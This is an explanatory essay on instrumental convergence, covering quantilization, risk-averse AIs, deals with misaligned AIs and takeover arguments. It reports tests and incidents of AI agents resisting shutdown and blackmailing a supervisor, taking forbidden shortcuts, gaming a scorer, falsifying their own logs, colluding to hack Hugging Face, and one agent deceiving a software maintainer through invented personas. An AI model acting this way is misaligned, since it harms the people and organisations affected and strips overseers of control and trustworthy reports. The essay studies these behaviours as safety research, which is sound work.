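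Quantilization is an attempt to solve this problem. Jessica Taylor developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) defines a $q$-quantilizer as one that ranks these actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top proportion $q$. If $q$ is 0.01, it chooses from the best 1%, and it is more likely to choose actions that are more common in the base distribution.

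Discarding the other 99% makes each remaining action at most 100 times as likely as before. It follows that if $c(a)$ is the harm an action does, and this is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c(a)] \leq \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c(a)]$$

The designers don't need to know how to measure $c$. If a person in the AI's position would seize control of a country's power grid one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so at most one time in 10,000, however much that would help it achieve its goal. A maximiser might do it every time. According to MIRI, Taylor shows that no other strategy with this kind of guarantee does better.

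A quantilizer is also unlikely to build a maximiser if doing so is rare in its base distribution. The base distribution therefore has to be chosen well. If it came from the behaviour of AI engineers, who build powerful optimising systems, building a maximiser might not be rare.

The guarantee also gets weaker as the agent gets better at its task. To find a plan that only one person in a million would think of, a quantilizer needs a $q$ of about one in a million, and the guarantee then doesn't rule out its seizing the power grid every time. Quantilization limits harm by giving up most unusual plans, including good ones. MIRI expects it to reduce both the benefits and the risks of very intelligent AI systems. Taylor suggests a version that would restrict the agent's impact only in a chosen area.

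MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. To illustrate one difficulty, suppose a seizure takes three steps, and a person would take each one time in a thousand, independently of the others. The person would complete all three one time in a billion. A 0.01-quantilizer that chose separately at each step could take each step up to one time in ten, a hundred times as often as the person. It could then complete the seizure up to one time in a thousand, a million times as often as the person.

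It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer. LessWrong's reference page on *Quantilization* describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. An author at the research organisation Forethought calls training one an open problem in a 2026 discussion on the organisation's newsletter site.

### Training AIs to be risk-averse

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes changing the shape of the utility curve instead, by training AIs so that each extra dollar or hour of computing is worth less to them than the one before. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. It could still maximise expected utility, whether its final goal was following instructions or making paperclips.

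The proposed utility function has the same form as that of the quickly satiable agent:

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

Here $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments, and a higher $\alpha$ makes it more risk-averse. With this function, the AI's willingness to take a gamble over a given sum doesn't depend on how rich it already is, so gaining resources doesn't make it bolder.

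Suppose a misaligned AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe, and that there is a 51% chance people would keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, an offer of $394 is enough for it to cooperate, because that sum gives it 98% of the maximum utility. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is equivalent to paying it about 10 cents a day. If copies of the AI cared only about their own pay, developers would have to pay each copy. An AI with linear utility would demand more than half the universe even if it trusted people completely.

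The AI doesn't need to be this cautious. With an $\alpha$ of 0.000001, it is nearly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,001, so it would take sensible risks in ordinary business. An offer of $3.94 million would still prevent the rebellion.

Risk aversion also makes the deals from the previous section much cheaper. The secure agent, which had a 72% chance of a successful takeover, required an offer worth about 80% of what it could seize if it thought people were 90% likely to pay. With an $\alpha$ of 0.01, it would accept about $161. If it thought people were only 50% likely to pay, no offer would be large enough, as before. An AI this risk-averse compares the probability of being paid with the probability of a successful takeover, and the amount it could seize hardly affects its decision.

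Forethought accepts that an AI almost certain to succeed would rebel even if offered a deal, because no promise could be more reliable than its own chance of winning. It hopes to make deals like the one Redwood Research describes before AIs reach that point, perhaps with the same AI at an earlier stage of training.

A risk-averse AI might therefore wait until it was strong enough. With the growth rate used in the timing model, the quickly satiable agent's chance of success would pass its 99.995% threshold after about 20 years. If it had held 1% of all resources until then, it would have almost nothing left to gain, so a slight inhibition might stop it. If people had given it very little, it would have reached its threshold much sooner.

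Too much risk aversion can also cause problems, because an AI trained to be extremely cautious about world conquest could become eager to steal small amounts. Suppose an AI can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With an $\alpha$ of 0.01 it cooperates, but with an $\alpha$ above about 0.07 it steals, because $10 already gives it about half the utility it could ever have.

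Threats might also make resources more valuable to an AI with modest final goals. An AI that wanted only to protect one small garden might want an army if it expected a powerful enemy to attack. This is why Forethought aims to change the AI's attitude to resources directly, whatever its final goal. But an AI that understood the threat might have a reason to abandon the new attitude.

Training would probably have to use small sums, because developers can't offer an AI real choices about the fate of the universe. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026) tests whether caution learned this way extends to enormous stakes. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to make risk-averse choices between low-stakes gambles, then gave it choices with astronomical stakes. Before training, it chose a safe option labelled "Cooperate" 2.45% of the time.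 It did so about 65% of the time after training on examples of good answers, 67% after a method called tie training, and 46% after direct preference optimisation, which compares better and worse answers. Other small models showed similar effects, and the caution partly carried over from money to other goods, such as computing time and lives saved.

This is a large change across 98 orders of magnitude, but the model's cooperation is still far from reliable. A model that cooperates 67% of the time would have about a 14% chance of cooperating in all five of five independent choices. The choices were hypothetical, so they show how the model answers questions about gambles rather than what it would do with a real chance to rebel. In a forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one of its authors is unsure whether training could make a superintelligence reliably risk-averse in situations very unlike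 its training, but thinks the chances are somewhat better for AIs that come before superintelligence.

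## What tests and incidents show about timing, means and scale

Other tests let AI systems act on their choices, and in July 2026 AI agents attacked real organisations during two cybersecurity tests. These tests and attacks show when particular systems acted, by what means and how far they went.

Tests and incidents don't automatically support the instrumental convergence thesis. A model that disables its off-switch may do so because staying on helps with its goal. But it may also have misunderstood its instructions, taken the situation to be fictional, or learned in training that finishing a task earns a reward.

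### Do models resist shutdown in order to survive?

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doesn't dispute that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but he denies that we can learn much from this about whether future systems would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

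Anthropic's researchers put 16 models through scenarios of this kind. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, rates the evidence for self-preservation from this study and one other as "weak positive". One problem is that the scenarios made a harmful act the only way for a model to preserve its goal, so the models may have treated them as puzzles with one solution. Some models also justified their actions by their value to the company, not by a wish to keep operating. However, Anthropic's researchers thought the artificial set-up might lead them to underestimate how often models would behave this way in real use.

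*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) attributes such behaviour to instrumental convergence rather than a survival instinct. But a model that was solving a puzzle or continuing a dramatic story might also have sent the threat, so we can't tell from the blackmail alone which explanation is right.

A simpler test comes closer to separating them. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) avoided the shutdown and carried on between 88% and 95% of the time. When told to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything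 else.

Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they said they would wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system. If the models had been resisting to survive, this news should have given them a stronger reason to resist.

The follow-up suggests that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance, but the resistance could still be instrumental. A model whose goal is to finish the problems has a reason to avoid shutdown, as Omohundro's chess robot does, and a clear instruction to stop gives it a different goal. The results are stronger evidence against the idea that models will resist shutdown whatever their instructions are.

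Thorstad adds that the difficulty is mostly with Grok 4, and that the results for the other twelve models might be evidence against widespread resistance. This seems to understate the resistance of o3 and GPT-5, which resisted about nine times in ten unless told not to.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for a preference to survive by changing only the model's role. The model compares a system already in use with a possible replacement, once as the existing system and once as the replacement, with the same performance figures both times. A recommendation that changes with the role is evidence of bias. The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than 2% better, as we would expect of an agent that gives survival some, but limited, weight. However, the replacement's role is to argue for its own installation, so some of the difference may come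 from models acting as advocates.

### When models take a forbidden shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models the same seven computer tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the model had to stop a cloud service from running out of budget. It could scale the service down and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the shortcut was to disable a shutdown control or leave hidden notes for later sessions.

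Each model attempted all eight versions of each task three times, for 168 attempts per model and 1,680 in all. The models took the shortcut in 86 attempts, or 5.1%. The table breaks these down by version. Most of its counts were calculated from the differences in rates that the paper gives.

| Version of the task | Attempts with a shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
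| As above, but somebody is watching | 6 |
| As above, but the rule is vague | 14 |
| As above, but success is critical | 4 |
| As above, but success is critical and the framing existential | 3 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

The shortcut was useful in seven of the eight versions, but even when it was also allowed, the models took it only 8% of the time. This supports Gallow's point that an agent doesn't necessarily pursue what is useful to it.

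When the shortcut was allowed, making it useless reduced the number of cases from 17 to 1. This is the benchmark's clearest evidence that the models chose shortcuts as a means to an end. But as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out, usefulness for one assigned task doesn't establish convergence across many goals.

Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, and the models' records show why. A review confirmed that the shortcut served the task in 83 of the 86 cases, and in 74 of those the model had tried the official procedure first. It had usually also opened the rule or another document that marked the boundary before taking the shortcut.

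The rule built from Carlsmith's factors can explain why raising the stakes had no effect. The official procedure worked almost every time in those versions, so making success more important raised the value of following the rules as much as the value of breaking them. Blocking the procedure removes most of the value of following the rules and leaves the value of breaking them unchanged. The benchmark didn't combine a blocked procedure with critical stakes, which is where higher stakes should matter most.

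In a small follow-up, two of Google's Gemini models faced blocked procedures in the three tasks where models had taken the most shortcuts. They took the shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts. This fell to 4 of 18 with any one of three changes: a reminder of the policy, a statement of the limit in the prompt, or an official way for the models to report that they were stuck. The reporting option improves the benign alternative, while the reminder and the stated limit probably strengthen the models' aversion to the shortcut.

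In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) found a similar link between difficulty and misbehaviour. They had seven models act as administrators of a computer system and gave each of them ten consecutive tasks in a single conversation. They counted a model as power-seeking if it acquired resources, avoided oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task required. An AI judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with the judge on 40 of them. Models were power-seeking in 8.7% of the tasks that took them 16 to 20 steps, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer.

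In half of the runs, the instructions warned that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. If models seek power mainly to survive, this threat should have made them do it more often. The judge flagged power-seeking in 14 of 700 tasks with neither a threat nor a warning, and in 7 of 700 with only the threat. When the instructions also warned that somebody would review the model's methods, it flagged 15 of 700 with the threat and 15 of 700 without it. These counts are too small to establish that the threat reduced power-seeking, but they show no sign of an increase.

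### From an impossible task to an attack

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to use one specified flaw in a program to obtain secret data as proof of success. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way, which means many agents had an impossible task.

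METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. OpenAI let two staff from METR, which tests AI systems, and a Redwood Research employee examine the agents' records. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but agents that were stuck discovered they could leave messages on a shared system. On the evening of 8 July, one of them started what became the main message board by asking for help. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

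Within hours, the agents had worked out how to obtain the secret data without using the specified flaw. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the automated scorer would check their method, so agents on the board began looking for ways to fool the scorer.

On 10 July, an agent found working login details for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to learn how the scorer worked from records stored there. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to read files on the company's servers. The share of agents on the board taking part then rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%, and about 700 took part in total. Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR doesn't know, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

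The agents therefore did not wait for a better moment once they had a way in. Each would stop running when its limited budget ran out, which put it in much the same position as the short-lived agent in the timing model. Agents near the end of their budgets were also among the first to volunteer for risky experiments. The model fits this behaviour only in hindsight, because predicting it would have required knowing the agents' hazard rate and what they would discover.

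Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project.

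A faulty prompt led some agents to believe they had no permitted way to succeed. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. But agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. Lacking a permitted way to succeed therefore makes this behaviour more likely, but isn't necessary for it.

None of this tests Bostrom's prediction that an AI might cooperate for years before it strikes. The experiments lasted hours or days, and a model that was waiting would have looked like a well-behaved one. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 of 1,680 attempts in which a model clearly mentioned that it might be in a test, and in ten of those it didn't take the shortcut. They can't tell how many models suspected a test without saying so.

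### Different means under the same conditions

Comparisons between models in the same situation are the most informative. In one version of the cloud-budget task, the official procedure left both GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 short by 500 credits, and more credits would have been equally useful to both. GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and said the finance department would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

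Across the whole benchmark, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 17% of their attempts and the other eight models in about 2%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. A model that took the shortcut 1% of the time would have about an 18% chance of never doing so in 168 attempts, so these results don't prove that the two models never would.

The threat of termination in *SysAdmin* affected models in very different ways. It made OpenAI's GPT-5.2 more likely to pass tests without doing the work, a habit that in one run had led it to delete a test it couldn't pass. Claude Opus 4.6 went back to repair tasks it had failed and openly gave its pass rate as the reason. Grok 4 became twice as likely to refuse a security alert's instruction to abandon its task. Surviving would have helped all three continue their work, and the thesis gives no reason to expect each to use a different method.

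The security alert separately tested whether models would accept a change to their task. It contained a code that the models had received at the start as proof that such an alert was genuine. The table compares how the models responded to the alert with how often they sought power. Azarm and colleagues corrected the figures in the second column for mistakes by the AI judge.

| Model | Tasks with power-seeking | Average score for resisting a change of task, from 0 to 1 |
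|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.0% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 0.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.8% | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.3% | 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro sought power most often but almost always accepted the alert, while Claude Opus 4.6 rarely sought power but usually refused to stop. Bostrom's list includes both acquiring resources and keeping one's goal, but how a model behaved on one poorly predicted how it behaved on the other.

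The behavior in both columns has innocent explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro often started the next task on its list before anyone had assigned it, apparently because it had hallucinated the instructions. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of this to hallucination rather than an attempt to gain influence. Claude treated the code as possibly copied by an attacker because the alert arrived as an ordinary user message, and GPT-5.2 requested a signed alert. A careful human administrator might have had the same doubts. But whatever the reason, people will have trouble stopping models that treat genuine orders to stop as probable fraud.

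In AISI's test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs combined. This suggests a real difference between the models, but the runs weren't fully independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The faulty prompts could also explain part of the gap if they affected some models more than others.

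Mythos 5's main method was deception. It invented several people and used them to pressure the software project's volunteer maintainer to accept its code. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. AISI had neither told the agents to deceive anyone nor told them not to. AISI isn't sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought it was in a fictional exercise, so role-play remains a possible explanation.

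The agents that attacked Hugging Face used all four means distinguished earlier. They broke into the company's systems, which is seizure. They cooperated with each other on a large scale, and one agent assigned work to hundreds of others. METR also found a few trades, in which one agent offered to watch over another's work if the other did the same.

At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset were interested in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed to falsify small parts of those records. In the cases METR saw, the agents always said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, but people would rely on the same records to find out what the agents had done.

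About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares don't show which model was more likely to attack, because they also depend on how many copies of each OpenAI was running.

### How far the agents went

GLM-5.1 took exactly as many credits as it was missing, although taking more might have protected it against later shortages. Grok 4 Fast stopped much sooner, usually giving up on difficult tasks after four or five steps. It completed at most 43% of its tasks in any version of the experiment, and it had no confirmed cases of power-seeking in 400 tasks. This may reflect a lack of persistence more than an aversion to seeking power.

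Mythos 5 was far more persistent. After its false identities failed to persuade the maintainer, it considered creating another one and starting again. But neither it nor any other agent in AISI's test tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems, even though more control over those systems might have been useful.

The attack on Hugging Face grew as large as it did partly because OpenAI had, by mistake, not set up the check that the agents were trying to defeat. In the first few hours, the agents learned to obtain secret data that they could have submitted for full marks, but they went on to gain wider internet access, control of an outside company's rented computing and access to Hugging Face's private files.

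Like Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its paperclip, these agents had a modest goal and weren't sure of meeting it. But Bostrom's agent is almost certain that it has succeeded, while these agents thought they would probably fail. Correcting one false belief might have ended the search on its first day without changing what the agents wanted.

Many agents also took risks that seem to conflict with self-preservation. Some volunteered for experiments that could crash their own run or make their task impossible, so that the others could learn from them. Others set up automatic reports about the scorer that would reach the board only after the agents who wrote them had stopped running. One of these agents described doing this as altruistic.

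A few of these choices make sense as ordinary calculations. Agents thought the scorer would disqualify any agent that had already seen the secret data, and recruiters on the board told such agents they had nothing left to lose. In Carlsmith's terms, the benign alternative was worth almost nothing to them, so a small chance of success was enough. Another agent had a program ready to interfere with the scorer during submission. It estimated that this would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its result in more than 20%, and it removed the program minutes before submitting.

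This reasoning doesn't explain why agents made sacrifices that could benefit only others. METR reports that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", and an OpenAI researcher said that training had sometimes rewarded cooperation between agents. The agents may also have treated requests on the board as instructions. Bostrom's exception for software that can copy itself doesn't cover these agents, because it applies when the copies share a goal, and each agent had its own task to pass.

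METR's account has limits. The records were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, which may have made the agents' motives look better than they were. METR also couldn't question the research model, and most of the agents were copies of it.

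From the instrumental convergence thesis alone, someone might have expected the agents to seek more access and computing power, as they did, but not to attack Hugging Face in particular. They attacked it to find out how a benchmark graded their answers, which would be of little use to an agent with most other goals. One explanation is that training with rewards had taught them to pursue passing scores. One of the investigators later wrote about the incident in a Planned Obsolescence blog post titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

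## Which conclusions about risk need the missing details

We may be able to know that people would lose a conflict with a far more capable AI without knowing when or how it would act. Someone who failed to foresee the attack on Hugging Face, for example, might still be right about how such a conflict would end. This suggests a reply to the complaint that the instrumental convergence thesis leaves so much open.

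### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares give this reply in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. On the supplement's page *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they use the example of Stockfish 17, a chess program that plays far better than they do. They write that they couldn't predict its moves without playing at least as well as it does, but they could easily predict that it would beat them. They think the same is true of an AI acting in the real world, and that as the AI gets smarter, it becomes easier to predict that it will achieve its goals even though its actions become harder to predict.

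The book's introduction, which Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, calls such predictions "easy calls". Anyone who buys one lottery ticket can expect to lose, even without knowing which numbers the lottery will draw. Yudkowsky and Soares treat their story of human extinction as a hard call, and the supplement's *Resources for Part II* describes it as one scenario, not a prediction.

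Yudkowsky and Soares are right that we can predict a result without predicting the route, provided that nearly all the likely routes lead to it. But in their chess example, we already know that Stockfish is trying to win, that we lose if it wins, and that both sides start with the same pieces. The instrumental convergence thesis provides no such information about a superintelligence. They therefore need three further premises: the AI has a decisive advantage, its goals leave no room for people, and people's resources are worth taking.

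### A decisive advantage

The Effective Altruism Forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that the chess prediction depends on a fair start. It puts the program AlphaZero at about 3,500 on the Elo scale for chess players and a grandmaster at about 2,500. With that 1,000-point lead, AlphaZero would score about 99.7% of the available points. But the post estimates that each missing pawn lowers a player's effective rating by about 200 points. Without its queen, AlphaZero would play at about 1,500 and score about 0.3%.

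By this rough conversion, a handicap of five pawns, about the value of a rook, would make the game even. An AI that owns no factories and runs on computers its developers control also starts with a handicap. Whether its advantage in skill is decisive depends on how large that handicap is.

If an AI's advantage over people is decisive even after allowances are made, people would lose whenever it acted and whatever plan it chose, so we don't need to know the timing or the means to predict the outcome. Carlsmith describes takeover in this situation as easy and possible by many paths, and Tarsney expects such near-absolute power to tempt most agents.

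However, the AI must have this advantage when it acts, and it might not. According to the supplement's page on instrumental convergence, a superintelligence would want to stop people from building rivals, but it doesn't control when they will succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this deadline might force a young AI to act too soon. In the timing model, the agents under the most pressure acted when their chance of success was 50% or 20%, and the result of such an attempt is hard to predict.

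The same page also says that, other things being equal, the AI would prefer plans in which other agents make few or no important decisions. This counts against trade and cooperation, which depend on what the other side decides. But if the AI needs people's help, a plan that relies on them may still be the most likely to succeed. The page suggests that the AI might begin by hiring people for small, harmless-looking tasks, and only later have its own factories and supply chains.

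### Goals that leave no room for people

A decisive advantage doesn't determine what the AI does with it. A chess champion, for example, can lose to her daughter on purpose. Predicting disaster therefore also requires assuming that the AI has goals that people's survival and freedom would not serve.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to care about a large number of strange things, perhaps a hundred and perhaps ten million. Having so many goals would help explain why it might never have enough resources. Suppose each goal has a 1% chance of being open-ended, meaning that more resources always help achieve it. If the chances are independent, an AI with 100 goals has a 63% chance of having at least one that is open-ended, and an AI with 1,000 goals is almost certain to have one.

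But the same calculation applies to concern for people. If each goal had a 1% chance of including some concern for human survival, an AI with 100 goals would have a 63% chance of caring at least a little.

A small share of the Sun's energy might be enough for humans to survive. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with a shell to collect its energy. Leaving a gap so that sunlight could reach the Earth would reduce the energy the AI collects by a fraction of about $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and says that Arnault would refuse.

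The comparison shows that an agent completely indifferent to people may not spare them even if doing so would use few of its resources. The supplement's *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* makes a similar point about chimpanzees, whose habitat people destroy despite having plenty of land elsewhere.

We can also use Yudkowsky's figure to estimate how indifferent the AI would have to be. If it valued energy in proportion to the amount, it would leave the gap as long as it valued sparing the Earth more than about one two-billionth of all the energy it could collect. The premise must therefore be that the AI's goals give almost no weight to people, which is a much stronger claim than that its goals differ from ours.

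Yudkowsky and Soares could reply in two ways. First, an AI might care about something only loosely related to human welfare, which it could satisfy better without today's humans. Second, by sparing people, the AI would risk more than the loss of some sunlight, because people left alone might build a rival AI or use nuclear weapons. If this gave the AI even a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything, its expected loss would be about 2,200 times the loss from the sunlight.

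But an AI with a decisive advantage could probably remove those dangers by taking control of the weapons and computers, without killing everyone. So the argument that people would lose control of their future seems stronger than the argument that they would all die.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for these premises separately. According to the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 5*, the book discusses why an AI wouldn't leave us alone and whether it would value humans as trading partners.

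### The missing claim about degree

Thorstad and Gallow could accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about chess. They object that nobody has shown that AIs will have the kind of goals this prediction requires.

Thorstad uses a six-step version of the argument, taken from Carlsmith, which makes it easier to see where the gap is:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
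2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

Instrumental convergence is part of the usual case for steps 3 and 4. Thorstad thinks the argument needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, his claim about how far agents would go, to get from there to step 5. He thinks Gallow showed that we can't derive dangerous power-seeking from ignorance about an agent. We have to add assumptions about what the agent is like, and Thorstad suggests that these should cover its design, its ability to learn values and its training environment.

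Yudkowsky and Soares do make such assumptions. They hold that current methods can produce an enormous variety of goals that researchers can hardly predict or shape. Thorstad expects serious errors to become less likely as systems become more capable and train on more varied data. They disagree mostly about training, so more examples of systems winning in ways people couldn't foresee won't settle the dispute.

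Tarsney suggests that in one sense the exact probabilities don't matter, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would have power-seeking tendencies would be "more than enough to worry about". He isn't estimating the chance at 50%, and he says he has given no argument that real AIs' goals will be anything like random.

His remark justifies precautions more easily than it justifies a forecast. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent has such tendencies, a 20% chance that they are then strong enough for it to seek control over humanity, and a 10% chance that it would then succeed. These invented figures give a 1% chance of catastrophe. Few people would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing, even though they wouldn't predict a crash. Thorstad could reply that the 20% is the figure for which he has found no good argument. He also thinks that the level of political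 concern about these risks calls for an equally strong argument.

### Four conclusions about risk

How much the missing details matter depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. The table compares four common ones.

| Conclusion | What it requires besides the thesis | Gaps it has to fill | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not assume an AI will accept shutdown | The AI may have a goal it could serve by running longer, and nobody can be sure that it has a stronger reason to comply | None in detail | Reliable evidence that it complies even when it has most to lose |
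| Expect failed early attempts as a warning | Some AIs act before they are strong enough, in ways people notice | Timing and means | AIs that wait, or whose first serious attempt succeeds |
| Agreements with AI systems can work | The AI wants something people can give, trusts them to give it, and can't do much better by force | Means, magnitude and trade-offs | An insatiable AI that is almost certain to win |
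| Catastrophe is the default | Most of the powerful AIs that developers are likely to build could take over and have goals that leave people almost nothing | Mainly magnitude, if the advantage is decisive | Satiable goals, slight concern for people, or strong inhibitions |

The conclusion about shutdown needs the fewest missing details because it is about how confident people should be. Tarsney explains that if most possible goals give an agent a reason to do something, and developers can't easily verify which goals it has, they shouldn't be extremely confident before deployment that the agent won't do it. They can install a second off-switch without knowing when or how an AI might interfere with the first. The shutdown tests support this caution, since OpenAI's o3 almost always allowed a shutdown when told to allow it but usually avoided one without that instruction.

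Whether early failures will warn people depends on which AIs have the opportunity to fail. The Hugging Face attack was a warning of a kind, but the agents responsible were pursuing test scores and had little time. An AI with longer-term plans might not have exploited the same weakness, so a long period without failed attempts would be weak evidence that AIs are safe.

People who expect agreements to work sometimes hope that several superintelligences would restrain each other. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AIs that had agreed to divide the available resources would not want to divide them again with newcomers. This is a good reason to doubt that people would benefit from a bargain among AIs that no longer needed them. It is a much weaker objection to agreements that people make earlier, while they still control things the AIs want.

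Expecting early warnings is in some tension with expecting catastrophe by default, because attempts usually fail when the AI lacks a decisive advantage. The two expectations are consistent if weaker AIs come first and people don't learn enough from their failures.

### What would fill the gaps

Information about an AI's options may be the easiest to get, because much of it is about the world rather than the AI's mind. Developers can test how well a system hacks, how quickly they would notice, and what it could gain by asking. The results would help predict which means it would choose.

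Knowing when an AI will be replaced or face stronger rivals would help predict when it would act. A developer usually has some idea of when it will retire a model, though it may not know when a competitor will release a stronger one. To use these dates, we would also need to know how far into the future the AI's goals extend. Developers could test this by offering it a choice between a small reward now and a larger one later, but an AI that was hiding a long-term plan might deliberately take the smaller reward to appear impatient.

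To predict how far an AI would go, we would need to know whether the value of achieving its goals levels off and whether those goals include any concern for people, but we wouldn't need a complete list of them. No practical test could distinguish an AI that gives human survival one part in a billion of its concern from an AI that gives it none, yet on Yudkowsky's figures that difference could decide whether the Earth keeps its sunlight. To predict when an AI would risk its own survival for resources, we would need to know how it values success, its present position and destruction relative to one another.

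Since tests reveal so little about some of these goals, a theory of which goals training tends to produce would be especially useful.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, made an early attempt to include training in the power-seeking theorems. They narrow the set of all possible goals to the "training-compatible goal set", the reward functions under which everything the agent learned to do in training is optimal.

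In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent would earn the reward whether it had learned to go to the coin or to the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can choose to shut down. They assume that it can't return to any state it visited in training and that shutdown is also new to it. Rewards can't be negative, and the agent receives the shutdown reward only once.

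Suppose shutdown is worth 10, and an unfamiliar room next door is worth 0.5 for every step the agent spends there. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the room forever is worth 5, so the agent should shut down. If we swap the two rewards, staying in the room is worth 100 and shutdown is worth 0.5, so the agent should keep running. The agent saw neither state in training, so both goals fit its training equally well.

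Each further room of this kind allows a different swap. If there are $n$ of them, at least $n$ compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown for every one that favours shutdown. The share of goals that favour avoiding it is therefore at least

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

With nine rooms this is 90%, and with 99 rooms it is 99%. The agent's patience affects how many rooms count. If it can stay in a room once it arrives, rooms up to 22 steps away count at a discount factor of 0.9, and rooms up to 459 steps away count at 0.99.

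This improves on counting all possible goals, but Krakovna and Kramar still assume that training picks at random from the goals compatible with it. CoinRun gives a reason to doubt that assumption. Those goals could assign almost any values to states the agent had never seen, yet the agent ran reliably to the end of the level. Training seems to have favoured a simple extension of what had worked.

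A narrower version of Thorstad's objection to permutations also holds. Someone who has learned not to rob old ladies isn't equally likely to rob or help the first old man he meets, even though both choices fit his past behaviour.

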